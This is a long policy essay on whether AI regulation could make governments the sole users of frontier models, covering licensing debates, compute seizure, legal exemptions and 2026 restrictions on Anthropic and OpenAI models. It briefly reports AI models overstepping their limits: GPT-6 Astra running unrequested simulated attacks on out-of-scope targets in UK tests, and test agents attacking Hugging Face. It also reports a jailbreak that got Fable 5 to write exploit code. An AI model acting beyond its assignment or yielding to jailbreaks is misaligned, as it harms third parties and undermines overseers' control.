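An argument with many steps can feel more convincing than it should. If each of five steps has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five happening is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. At 50 per cent a step, it is about 3 per cent. But the second step is not essential, because a law that barred every private developer would leave only the state, even if small companies could afford to comply. The conclusion requires a ban on private use and an exemption for the government.

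### Howard, Lukianoff and Tabarrok

Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) began as a critical review of a white paper that proposed licensing. Howard, an AI researcher, argued that nobody can guarantee the safety of a general-purpose model, just as nobody can build a computer that can never be used to send a blackmail threat. A regulator that insists on a guarantee must therefore limit people to a restricted service, as ChatGPT was for GPT-4, instead of the model itself. People who hold the full model can retrain it for new purposes, study and change its weights, and use it to help build the next one, so everyone else falls further behind.

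Howard considered two possible futures. If AI stops improving before it can threaten society, licensing would do some harm to competition, which he thought people could tolerate. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, which is the future the rules were meant for, licensing would do more damage because it would give that technology to a small group.

But Howard did not expect the government to be the sole user. He estimated that training a model like GPT-4 cost around $100 million, which large companies and most governments could pay. He expected criminals to steal what they could not build. Some of these groups might become more powerful than any state. Among official bodies, the licensing board worried him most, because it would decide who could build the technology. In his account, companies still have the AI, but the state gains control rights over it.

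Greg Lukianoff's February 2024 testimony to a House Judiciary subcommittee comes closer to the sole-user claim. Lukianoff, who runs the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech organization, said that people who care about civil liberties fear "a government monopoly on advanced AI" more than they fear the spread of AI. He then called regulatory capture and a government-backed oligopoly more likely. He did not explain how the monopoly would come about, and his main concern was censorship.

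Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes the blog Maximum Progress, offered an explanation two months later in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024). He argued that politicians gain little by preventing harm that would fall on other countries or come after the next election, but gain a lot from military strength. He therefore expected governments to restrict private AI while racing to put AI into their own weapons, policing and propaganda. He compared this to nuclear technology, where governments cracked down on civilian use while building enormous arsenals. He concluded that regulation might slow AI as a whole but would speed up the worst uses relative to the rest.

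Howard explains how the public might lose access to superintelligence, and Tabarrok explains why a government would exempt itself from the regulation. Together they provide most of the argument that heavy regulation could leave the government as the only user, but neither reaches that conclusion.

### Later versions

The investor Marc Andreessen has warned mainly about oligopoly. In 2023 he said that big AI companies wanted a "government-protected cartel" (Fortune, 2023). The following year he claimed that Biden administration officials had told him not to fund AI startups and planned to let only a couple of cooperative companies thrive (TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration*, 2024). Altman, who had also met the administration, said he had never heard of such a plan (TechCrunch's *Sam Altman disputes Marc Andreessen's description of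 AI meetings with Biden administration*). Andreessen invests in startups, so he had a stake in the matter. Even in his account, the government would control a few companies, not replace them.

In April 2026, Lukianoff and a co-author returned to the subject in the R Street Institute's *AI, free speech, and America's real advantage over China*. They repeated his warning that a few regulators, companies and politicians might decide which questions people could ask an AI, but left out the government monopoly.

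Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had recently joined OpenAI, made the version of this argument that best fits the events of 2026. In June he warned on a podcast that the Trump administration was classifying its procedures for testing AI and centralizing oversight in the intelligence agencies. 24/7 Wall St.'s *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* (2026) quotes his fear of a future in which "access to frontier models is gated". Secrecy could lead to this even if compliance cost nothing, because a company cannot easily prepare for a test it knows nothing about, and outsiders cannot judge whether officials refused a model for a good reason. Meanwhile, the agency that runs the test can still use the model. OpenAI would benefit from quick approvals, but Ball said the policy would concern him whoever was president.

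Others think the sole user would be a foreign government. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* predicts that a Western ban would give China a monopoly. In *The Perpetual Technological Cage*, the first countries to build superintelligence forbid all others from building it, by force if necessary. Neither scenario requires a government to exempt itself from its own ban, because one country's ban does not bind another. Both assume that a country still trying to build superintelligence could succeed.

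### The cost of compliance

Suppose, for illustration, that a licence costs every developer, large or small, $50 million a year in tests, lawyers and security.

| Developer's annual revenue | Licence cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.1% |
| $5 billion | 1% |
| $500 million | 10% |
| $50 million | 100% |

A company can move far up this table in a short time. The licence would have cost Anthropic 13 per cent of its 2024 revenue, which was $386 million. At its revenue rate in the first half of 2026, the licence would cost it about 0.15 per cent.

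Training cost may be a better comparison than revenue, which overstates the burden on young companies because investors' money pays many of their bills. The licence would add 50 per cent to the cost of a $100 million model, but only 5 per cent to that of a $1 billion one. It would be hardest on developers who train good models cheaply. DeepSeek-R1 reportedly cost under $6 million to train, so the licence would have cost more than eight times as much.

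Andreessen's firm, a16z, has urged the White House to adopt rules that let small developers compete with large ones. It points out that more than 5,000 new American AI startups received funding between 2013 and 2023. But few of them are likely to have trained a frontier model, and a rule that covered only frontier models would not have applied to the rest.

A large developer would have no reason to leave the market over a $50 million licence. Anthropic made an operating profit close to $1 billion in the second quarter of 2026. The licence would have to cost about $4 billion a year, 80 times the figure in the example, to wipe out profits at that rate. Cost alone therefore produces an oligopoly of companies that can pay and still want to sell AI to the public.

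*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a set of short stories, imagines where such an oligopoly might lead. In one story, a law forbids anyone to train a model above a set amount of compute without a licence. Useful open-weight models become illegal, the big companies' profits double, and three corporations dictate policy to a weak government. In another, the agency that allocates compute rejects a harmless safety experiment but approves requests from Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril, partly because they fit its forms. The stories are deliberately exaggerated, but they illustrate how the effect on the state depends on the rule. A licence that big companies can easily afford may make them stronger than the government. Allocating compute favours the government's own contractors, which is closer to the outcome Tabarrok fears.

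### From licensing to a ban

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), the white paper that Howard criticized, had 24 contributors, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It proposed safety standards, reports to regulators and some means of enforcement. One option was to require a licence to release a frontier model, or perhaps even to train one. The paper described licensing as justified only for the most dangerous activities and possibly excessive for the models of 2023. It also said that a developer that could not make a severely dangerous model safe enough should not release it and should consider deleting it. This amounts to a ban on that model, but if the developer deleted it, the government could not use it either.

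They also conceded much of the critics' case. They wrote that licensing could centralize power in the licensed companies, and that regulators who relied on industry for expertise might come to favour it. Officials might also stretch the definition of a dangerous capability over time. The power to restrict frontier AI had "real potential for abuse" by narrow political interests or by corrupt or authoritarian regimes. They suggested subsidies for small developers, action against companies that abused their dominance, and waiting periods before regulators could work for the firms they had overseen. They had mostly questions about how to prevent abuse by the government itself, such as where to place the regulator and what checks it would need.

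Licensing does not necessarily lead to a government monopoly. In 1954 it helped end the American government's monopoly on nuclear reactors. But if a regulator refuses every application, licensing amounts to a ban, so the number of licences it grants matters more than whether a licensing system exists.

Howard wanted governments to regulate the use of AI but not its development, arguing that a model cannot cause harm until someone uses it. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 makes this position harder to defend, because the agents responsible were taking part in a developer's own test. Howard could reply that a test is a kind of use, but then his rules would have to apply inside the laboratory and would be much more like the rules he opposed.

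In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement does not distinguish companies from governments, so the ban would stop the Pentagon as well as OpenAI. It could leave the government as the sole user only if legislators exempted it or an agency secretly ignored the law.

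### Could the government take the chips instead?

A government might be able to end private training without forbidding it. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) explains that the president can use the Defense Production Act to make companies accept contracts needed for national defence, and to control the distribution of materials, services and facilities. If a government project took the necessary compute, nobody else could train a frontier model, which she calls a "de-facto ban". She says the act's text appears to allow this, but that experts dispute whether it would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

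The amount of compute in the world is another obstacle to a government monopoly. Epoch AI's figures put the total at roughly 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. If the US government had seized 90% of that, the remaining 2 million would still have exceeded the 1.74 million that OpenAI was using. Some of the world's chips are also outside the president's reach. A competitor would struggle to bring the remaining chips together, and the government would have nine times as many, so a seizure on that scale might well give it the best model. But others could still have powerful ones.

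Existing models also need far less compute to run than to train. If a government took over new training, companies could still run the models they already had, unless it also took the chips they run on. Taking those chips would shut down a service that a billion people use, and the public would almost certainly notice.

The compute needed to train a given model also tends to fall. Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence* notes that satellites can easily track today's huge data centres, but warns that within a few years superintelligence might need so few resources that monitoring becomes impossible. Howard expected volunteers to train models together on home gaming computers, and argued that strict enforcement would therefore mean surveillance of personal machines. Nobody has trained a frontier model that way, but a state that relied on controlling chips could not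 count on remaining the only user.

### Who is exempt?

Governments exempt their own security work from AI rules, at least in Europe. Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes systems that an organization sells or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. The Act's *Recital 24* bases the military exclusion partly on an EU treaty article that leaves national security the responsibility of each member state.

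The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption. A system that also has a civilian purpose must comply with the Act, and so must a military system later reused for civilian work, according to Modulos, which sells compliance software. If an army bought an ordinary commercial model, the developer would still have to meet the Act's requirements for civilian uses.

The exemption depends on a system's purpose, whoever owns it, so a private contractor that builds a targeting system is as exempt as a defence ministry. Its boundaries are uncertain. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, an analysis on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, argues that the exemption contradicts earlier EU case law and that a future court ruling might bring it into line with those decisions. National security is also hard to separate in practice from public security, which includes ordinary policing. An agency that does both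 might be tempted to describe all its work as national security.

Europe exempts intelligence agencies from duties that bind companies, but it does not ban companies that meet those duties from selling powerful models to the public. The fourth step of the argument is well supported, but an exemption alone gives the state more freedom than its citizens, not a monopoly.

Congress has not passed a licensing law for frontier AI in the United States, so there is no federal exemption of this kind. State laws still have a gap, because under the Constitution a state generally cannot regulate the federal government's operations without permission from Congress. A California rule could therefore bind Anthropic but not the National Security Agency.

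A law can bind the government that passes it. One of Tabarrok's examples, the National Environmental Policy Act, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their projects, and he writes that it regulates the federal government more strictly than anything else. He cites it as a law that went wrong. It has exemptions for oil, gas and highways but none for solar farms or high-speed rail, so a law meant to protect the environment now obstructs clean energy. He argues that well-organized groups win exemptions, and the armed forces are among the best-organized groups.

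Leaving AI unregulated would not restrain the armed forces either. One reader of Tabarrok's post asked how a lack of regulation would prevent a government from working on AI, and argued that anyone who wanted the state to stay out should support a rule prohibiting such work. Kokotajlo, replying to the same post, wanted developers to tell the public what their internal systems could do, so that nobody could build AGI in secret. He also shared part of the critics' fear, as he thought the rules then under discussion might spare the big companies that most needed to pause. He said his disillusionment about this was part of why he left OpenAI.

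A treaty would be another way to bind the state. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends a plan under which China and the United States would both know where all the AI chips are, so that neither could secretly break an agreement to restrict AI. Critics compared the plan to a "global panopticon", and it would give governments more power over private computing. But it would work only if it also covered each government's own chips, which the other side would fear most, so governments would have less freedom to build superintelligence themselves.

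### Restriction with very little regulation

The United States did not have this kind of heavy regulation in mid-2026. Ferguson wrote that June that the AI race was not "in any meaningful sense regulated". According to Hastings-Woodhouse, Biden's order on AI safety was the only binding federal rule aimed specifically at frontier development, and even that did not require developers to run any particular test. Trump revoked Biden's policy on his first day back in office (Techdirt, *Trump’s AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate*, 2026). In May 2026, after lobbying by David Sacks and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, he backed away from an order that would have created a government testing regime (Kahn, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, 2026), and the order he signed on 2 June was voluntary.

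Yet that same month federal officials were deciding which customers could use GPT-5.6. Members of the same administration had once made the critics' argument themselves. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalls that Vice President JD Vance had suggested AI companies might be asking for regulation to crush their competitors, while Sacks had accused them of using fear to capture their regulators. Officials restricted the model without any licensing law, which complicates the claim that heavy regulation is what leads to government control of access. A law might have limited them by setting criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal.

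The R Street Institute piece counts more than 1,200 AI bills introduced in 2025 and 145 enacted, most of them in state legislatures rather than Congress. Lukianoff and his co-author acknowledge that many of these bills are narrow. The example they criticize most, a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, requires impact assessments, documentation and disclosure. They object that such requirements push companies to make their models more cautious. That may be true, but a company that meets these requirements can still sell its model to anyone.

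A rule can also spare small firms by applying only above a threshold. Anderljung and colleagues discussed covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would need more than nine months to reach that total, so a startup without a data centre would be exempt. But as training methods improve, developers may eventually be able to build dangerous models with less compute than the threshold. One remedy in the paper is to lower the threshold over time, but that would bring smaller developers under the rules, so a threshold protects small firms only while dangerous models take a lot of compute to train.

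Even voluntary testing could give the state a head start of up to 30 days under the order of 2 June. That matters little at the recent pace of progress, but would matter much more if AI greatly sped up AI research. The developer would have the same head start, so the state would not be the only user. If an agency extended the review, it would prolong its advantage over everyone except the developer.

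Open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones by only months, limit how long this advantage can last. To remain the sole user, the government would have to stop developers from publishing comparable weights and persuade or force other countries to do the same. China would have little reason to agree unless the rule also applied to the US government.

Less regulation would not guarantee public access to the best models. *Taxi Driver* argues that without regulation, each laboratory makes the same decisions on its own and under uncertainty. For example, Anthropic limited Mythos to selected partners in April 2026. However, a company that withholds a model has a commercial reason to release it eventually, while an intelligence agency may have none.

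An emergency is the most likely time for a government to ban an AI system but exempt itself. After a serious attack by an AI system, Congress might forbid private companies to run anything similar within days, while the Pentagon argued that it needed the same system for defence. *Radical Optionality* proposes that governments avoid heavy regulation for now, but prepare for such decisions by collecting better information and building the expertise and legal powers to act if necessary. Officials who understood the technology might choose something narrower than a ban. But they would also have the legal powers to impose one, so legislators would need to decide in advance whether those powers applied to the government's own models.

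## Who was allowed to use the most capable models in 2026?

Events in 2026 provide an early test of the fear that the government will become the only user of the best AI. Between April and September, the general public could not use several of the most capable models, or could use only some of their abilities. The developers usually imposed these limits themselves, but in June the government ordered one company to suspend two models and asked another to hold back a model.

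### Anthropic's limit on Mythos

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. The general-purpose model had turned out to be unusually good at finding flaws in software. Willison (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that it had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said it wanted to give the software industry time to prepare, though no law required it to wait.

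About 40 organizations, most of them unnamed, received access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Amazon's cloud division also offered the model to an approved list of customers. It gave priority to companies that the internet depends on and to open-source maintainers, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). Anthropic later extended Glasswing to about 150 more organizations in over fifteen countries.

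One of the unnamed users was reportedly the National Security Agency (NSA). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) attributed this to two unnamed sources on 19 April, and Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to techpartner.news' *US security agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026). The report was awkward for the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA and was arguing in court that Anthropic's products endangered national security. Axios did not learn what the NSA was doing with the model, though most other users were checking their own systems for weaknesses. The evidence about Britain is firmer, because the NSA's British counterparts have themselves said they have access through the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

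At the end of April, Altman announced that OpenAI would similarly limit a new security model to approved users, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to roll out GPT-5.5-Cyber with restricted access* (2026).

Anthropic released a version of Mythos to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after the preview. The same underlying model came out under two names. Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that blocked dangerous requests, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that in April Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient.

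### The order to suspend Fable 5

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. The department used its export control powers, under which sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country can count as an export. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone, three days after Fable 5 became available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls for such a purpose.

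The department's letter did not explain the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model so that it ignores its safeguards. Amazon researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, they also succeeded. Anthropic argued that a general rule of recalling products over such narrow findings would halt nearly all new releases. The company had an interest in playing down the jailbreak, and The Cairo Review describes the full details as classified or disputed.

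Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and reported that it blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocked harmless coding work more often. On 26 June the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The controls lasted 18 days and the public outage 19.

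Anthropic did not say whether any government agency could use the two models during those weeks, but at least one, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was testing the repairs. By 30 June it had tried both the old safeguards and the new ones, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers found both extraordinarily strong. The order did not cover Anthropic's other models, so an agency still using the older Mythos Preview may not have noticed much difference.

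### The request to delay GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was offline. The White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked it to limit the model to a small group of partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

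OpenAI presented its compliance as voluntary, and officials published no legal basis for the request. But Tom's Hardware reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned Altman to warn him against a public release without approval. Lutnick's department had switched off a competitor's best models less than two weeks earlier, so refusing would have been very risky.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) states that the model did not reach the highest level of cyber risk in the company's own safety framework. In tests on Chrome and Firefox code, GPT‑5.6 found bugs but did not build a complete working attack by itself. Fortune (2026) reports that the public release came on 9 July, after 13 days of limited preview and what Altman called a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the Treasury secretary.

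### GPT-6 Astra's cyber features

OpenAI imposed the next limit itself. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company announced on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk, and that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected organizations, and paying ChatGPT users were due to get access within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI said it planned to loosen these limits for some users through a programme called Daybreak.

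The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that AISI, a UK government body, tested a pre-release version of Astra with the cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model carried out a simulated attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment. The result supports OpenAI's caution, and the test is also an example of a state agency using capabilities that the public could not.

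### The executive order and its 30 days

The order Trump signed on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), was supposed to make early government access routine. It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can attack and defend computers. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who will use it next.

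The government's 30 days of access come before release to those partners, who may get the model some time before the public. Nine weeks passed between Mythos Preview's release to partners and the launch of Fable 5. If the government had gotten access 30 days before the partners, it would have had it 93 days before the public. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days of government access, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

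Early access began before this order. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with CAISI since 2024. By May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI had also agreed to provide models before release, and CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The order's main change was to let an intelligence agency decide which models are covered.

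Other parts of the order would widen access by instructing officials to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

Nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorizes a licensing requirement, but the order leaves powers from other laws intact. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers. When Lutnick lifted the controls on Fable 5, he wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required", as quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had therefore needed a licence to serve foreign users for 18 days.

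### Changes after the summer

The White House finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large developers have read it, while open-source developers were largely left out.

Security does not require this much secrecy. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, but points out that export rules for encryption have long used public thresholds, such as key length, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Officials could do the same for AI by publishing the level of hacking ability that triggers a review.

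The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement de facto licensing and asks which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, bodies such as AISI could lose their early access, and fewer governments would share Washington's head start.

The companies kept releasing models to the public. By late November Anthropic was selling Fable 5.2 to subscribers and developers. It offered Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model, only to vetted organizations, though security teams and life scientists could apply. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz. He added that nobody had yet released an open model of Fable's class, about five months after Fable 5 appeared. Open-weight models may therefore limit exclusive access more slowly than Epoch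 AI's average lag of four months suggests.

### Comparing government and public access

| Model | Who restricted it | Authority | Who kept access | Time until wider access | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Anthropic | Its own decision | About 40 organizations at first, reportedly including the NSA | 63 days, until Fable 5 | Skill at finding software flaws |
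| Claude Fable 5 (June) | Commerce Department | Export controls | Americans under the order, but no customers in practice | 19 days | A reported jailbreak |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | Anthropic, then also the Commerce Department | Its own decision, then export controls | No customers at first, then some US organizations after 14 days | No general release | Fewer safeguards than Fable 5, then the same jailbreak |
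| GPT-5.6 (June) | OpenAI, at the request of two White House offices | No published legal basis | About 20 partners | 13 days | "Mythos-like" capability |
| GPT-6 Astra's full cyber features (September) | OpenAI | Its own safety framework | A small group of testers | No date given at launch | "Critical" cyber risk |

The strongest evidence for the fear that governments will keep the most capable models to themselves is that state agencies repeatedly got access before the public did. CAISI and AISI tested unreleased models, and the NSA reportedly had Mythos while ordinary customers did not. The Fable 5 order also showed that the US government could use existing powers to take a product away from what Anthropic said were hundreds of millions of people within a few hours, without giving a detailed reason. An administration that wanted a model for itself could try the same method, although a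 court might object.

But the government is not known to have been the only user in any of these cases. Private organizations received Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 at the same time as any agency, or soon after, and the developers could use their own models throughout. The Fable 5 order targeted foreigners, and every American customer could have kept the model if Anthropic had been able to verify nationality. Broad access to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 followed within three weeks. The delays cost the companies money but gave officials very little time to gain an advantage over everyone else.

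The limits that companies set themselves are evidence about a different danger, that of private control without public accountability. Anthropic chose most of the first users of Mythos without a public process, and OpenAI decided who could test Astra's full abilities. A citizen refused by either company had no more right of appeal than one refused by the NSA. Company and government decisions also became harder to separate over the summer. Anthropic had first limited Mythos 5 voluntarily, but after the June order it was coordinating with the government over which partners could regain access. It also promised designated agencies earlier access to its future models, along with staff and compute for testing them.

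Broad access has so far meant access to a version with safeguards. In Anthropic's published results, Fable 5.2, the public version, scored 74.6 per cent on a test of scientific research, and Mythos 5.2, the restricted one, scored 75.3. The gap comes from tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports cybersecurity scores only for Mythos. Both models start at the same price, so the need for permission keeps most people from using Mythos. From April to late November, Anthropic never offered the public its full cyber capabilities, which are probably what an intelligence agency wants most. This created a privileged group of companies and agencies, which grew during the year.

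This division depends on hacking being a fairly distinct skill, which classifiers can recognize and block without much harm to the model's other abilities. A safe public version would be much harder to make if the danger lay in the model's general ability to do research. Officials who feared that ability would have to withhold most of what made the model useful, and the difference between vetted and public access could be far larger than 0.7 percentage points.

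## How much can a government direct AI companies without taking them over?

The export controls that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 are one of several powers a US president can use against an AI company without taking it over. The president can also order the company to fill military contracts, shut it out of government work, or make the government one of its shareholders. Congress wrote most of the relevant laws with factories and foreign spies in mind, and judges have only begun to apply them to AI models.

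### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the president require companies to prioritize military orders. A company that receives a "rated" order must normally accept it and fill it before its other work. If that makes the company late for another customer, the Act protects it from a claim for damages. Wilful disobedience can bring a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

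The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities, which might let a government project take most of the country's compute. But before controlling the distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting that market. Other parts of the Act let the government expand production through loans and purchases, and demand information from companies, as Biden did in 2023.

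It is unclear whether a rated order could make a developer supply a model without its usual restrictions. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject a rated order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something the supplier does not supply. Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms, and that a Claude retrained to do what it now refuses would be a new product. The government could reply that Anthropic already gives the Pentagon looser terms than it gives ordinary customers, so the terms are negotiable. An order for an existing model would probably be easier to defend in court than an order to train a different one.

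Another exception covers things a company makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. It might protect the models that developers keep for their own researchers, which could be the ones a government wants most. However, this exception is in a regulation, which an administration can change much more easily than an Act of Congress.

### Why a seizure would be harder

The original DPA also let the president requisition property, but that part expired in 1953. The remaining Act contains no general power to take over a company. Ackerman hopes a future government will use the Act to impose terms close to confiscation, but that would probably require a new law.

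In April 1952, during the Korean War, a strike was about to stop steel production, so President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents stayed on to run the mills for the government. The Defense Production Act still allowed the government to requisition property at the time, but Truman's lawyers considered the procedure too slow for the emergency. In *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president could not seize the mills without authority from Congress.

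Later courts have relied heavily on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. He argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized his action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its wishes. Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labour disputes in 1947, so Truman was in the weakest position. A president who seized OpenAI's data centres by executive order would need a statute that allowed it. One candidate is a provision of the 1948 draft law, still in the US Code, that lets the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders. But it applies to goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic energy programme, and a general-purpose model does not clearly qualify.

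Congress could supply the authority, and one bill has raised the idea. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It is the source of the words "potential nationalization or other strategic measures", which The Cairo Review quotes from Senator Blackburn's draft. The bill would require developers of the largest models to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, with fines of at least $1 million a day for deploying a model without doing so. The department would also draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, and the bill mentions nationalization as one of them. Even if the bill passed, a president could not use it to justify seizing a laboratory, because the department would only be drawing up options.

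Even if a law authorized a seizure, the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay just compensation, usually the market value, for any private property it took for public use. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property under this clause, so model weights and training methods probably can too. Buying all of OpenAI at a valuation of $852 billion would cost about seven times the share of GDP that the Manhattan Project cost in its peak year.

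Taking a company temporarily could also be expensive. In 1951 the Supreme Court made the government pay a coal company for some of its mine's losses under wartime federal control, and a frontier developer can lose far more than a mine. The Takings Clause doesn't forbid a takeover, but it requires compensation, which would be lowest after a crash like the one Schneier and Sanders are waiting for. Rules that leave the owners in possession seldom require compensation, even when they are costly to obey, which gives officials a strong reason to prefer soft nationalization.

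### Anthropic's two exceptions

At one meeting in February 2026, the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with both compulsion and exclusion. Until then, the two had worked together closely. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, the terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control.

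In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, and the Pentagon asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners and from every other federal agency, or he might use the DPA to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed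 out that these threats contradict each other, because a company cannot easily be both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon the same day.

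On 2 March, in the memorandum that justified the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael called Anthropic hostile and the threat unacceptable. On the morning of 4 March, Michael, who had been negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the formal letter, dated 3 March, that same day.

### What a supply-chain-risk designation does

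The letter cited 10 USC 3252, a law that grew out of concern in Congress in 2010 that military computer systems could be attacked through their suppliers. It lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for weapons, intelligence or military command. The law defines supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it.

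The secretary must first consult procurement officials, decide in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and tell Congress why. The department's rules also require a risk assessment by its intelligence under secretary. Section 3252 does not let him exclude a company from other agencies or order defence contractors to cut all ties with it. In his announcement, Hegseth claimed much more authority than the law allowed. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, argued that the designation applied only to Claude's use on the department's contracts, so the vast majority of Anthropic's customers could ignore it. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* says that no American company had publicly received such a designation before.

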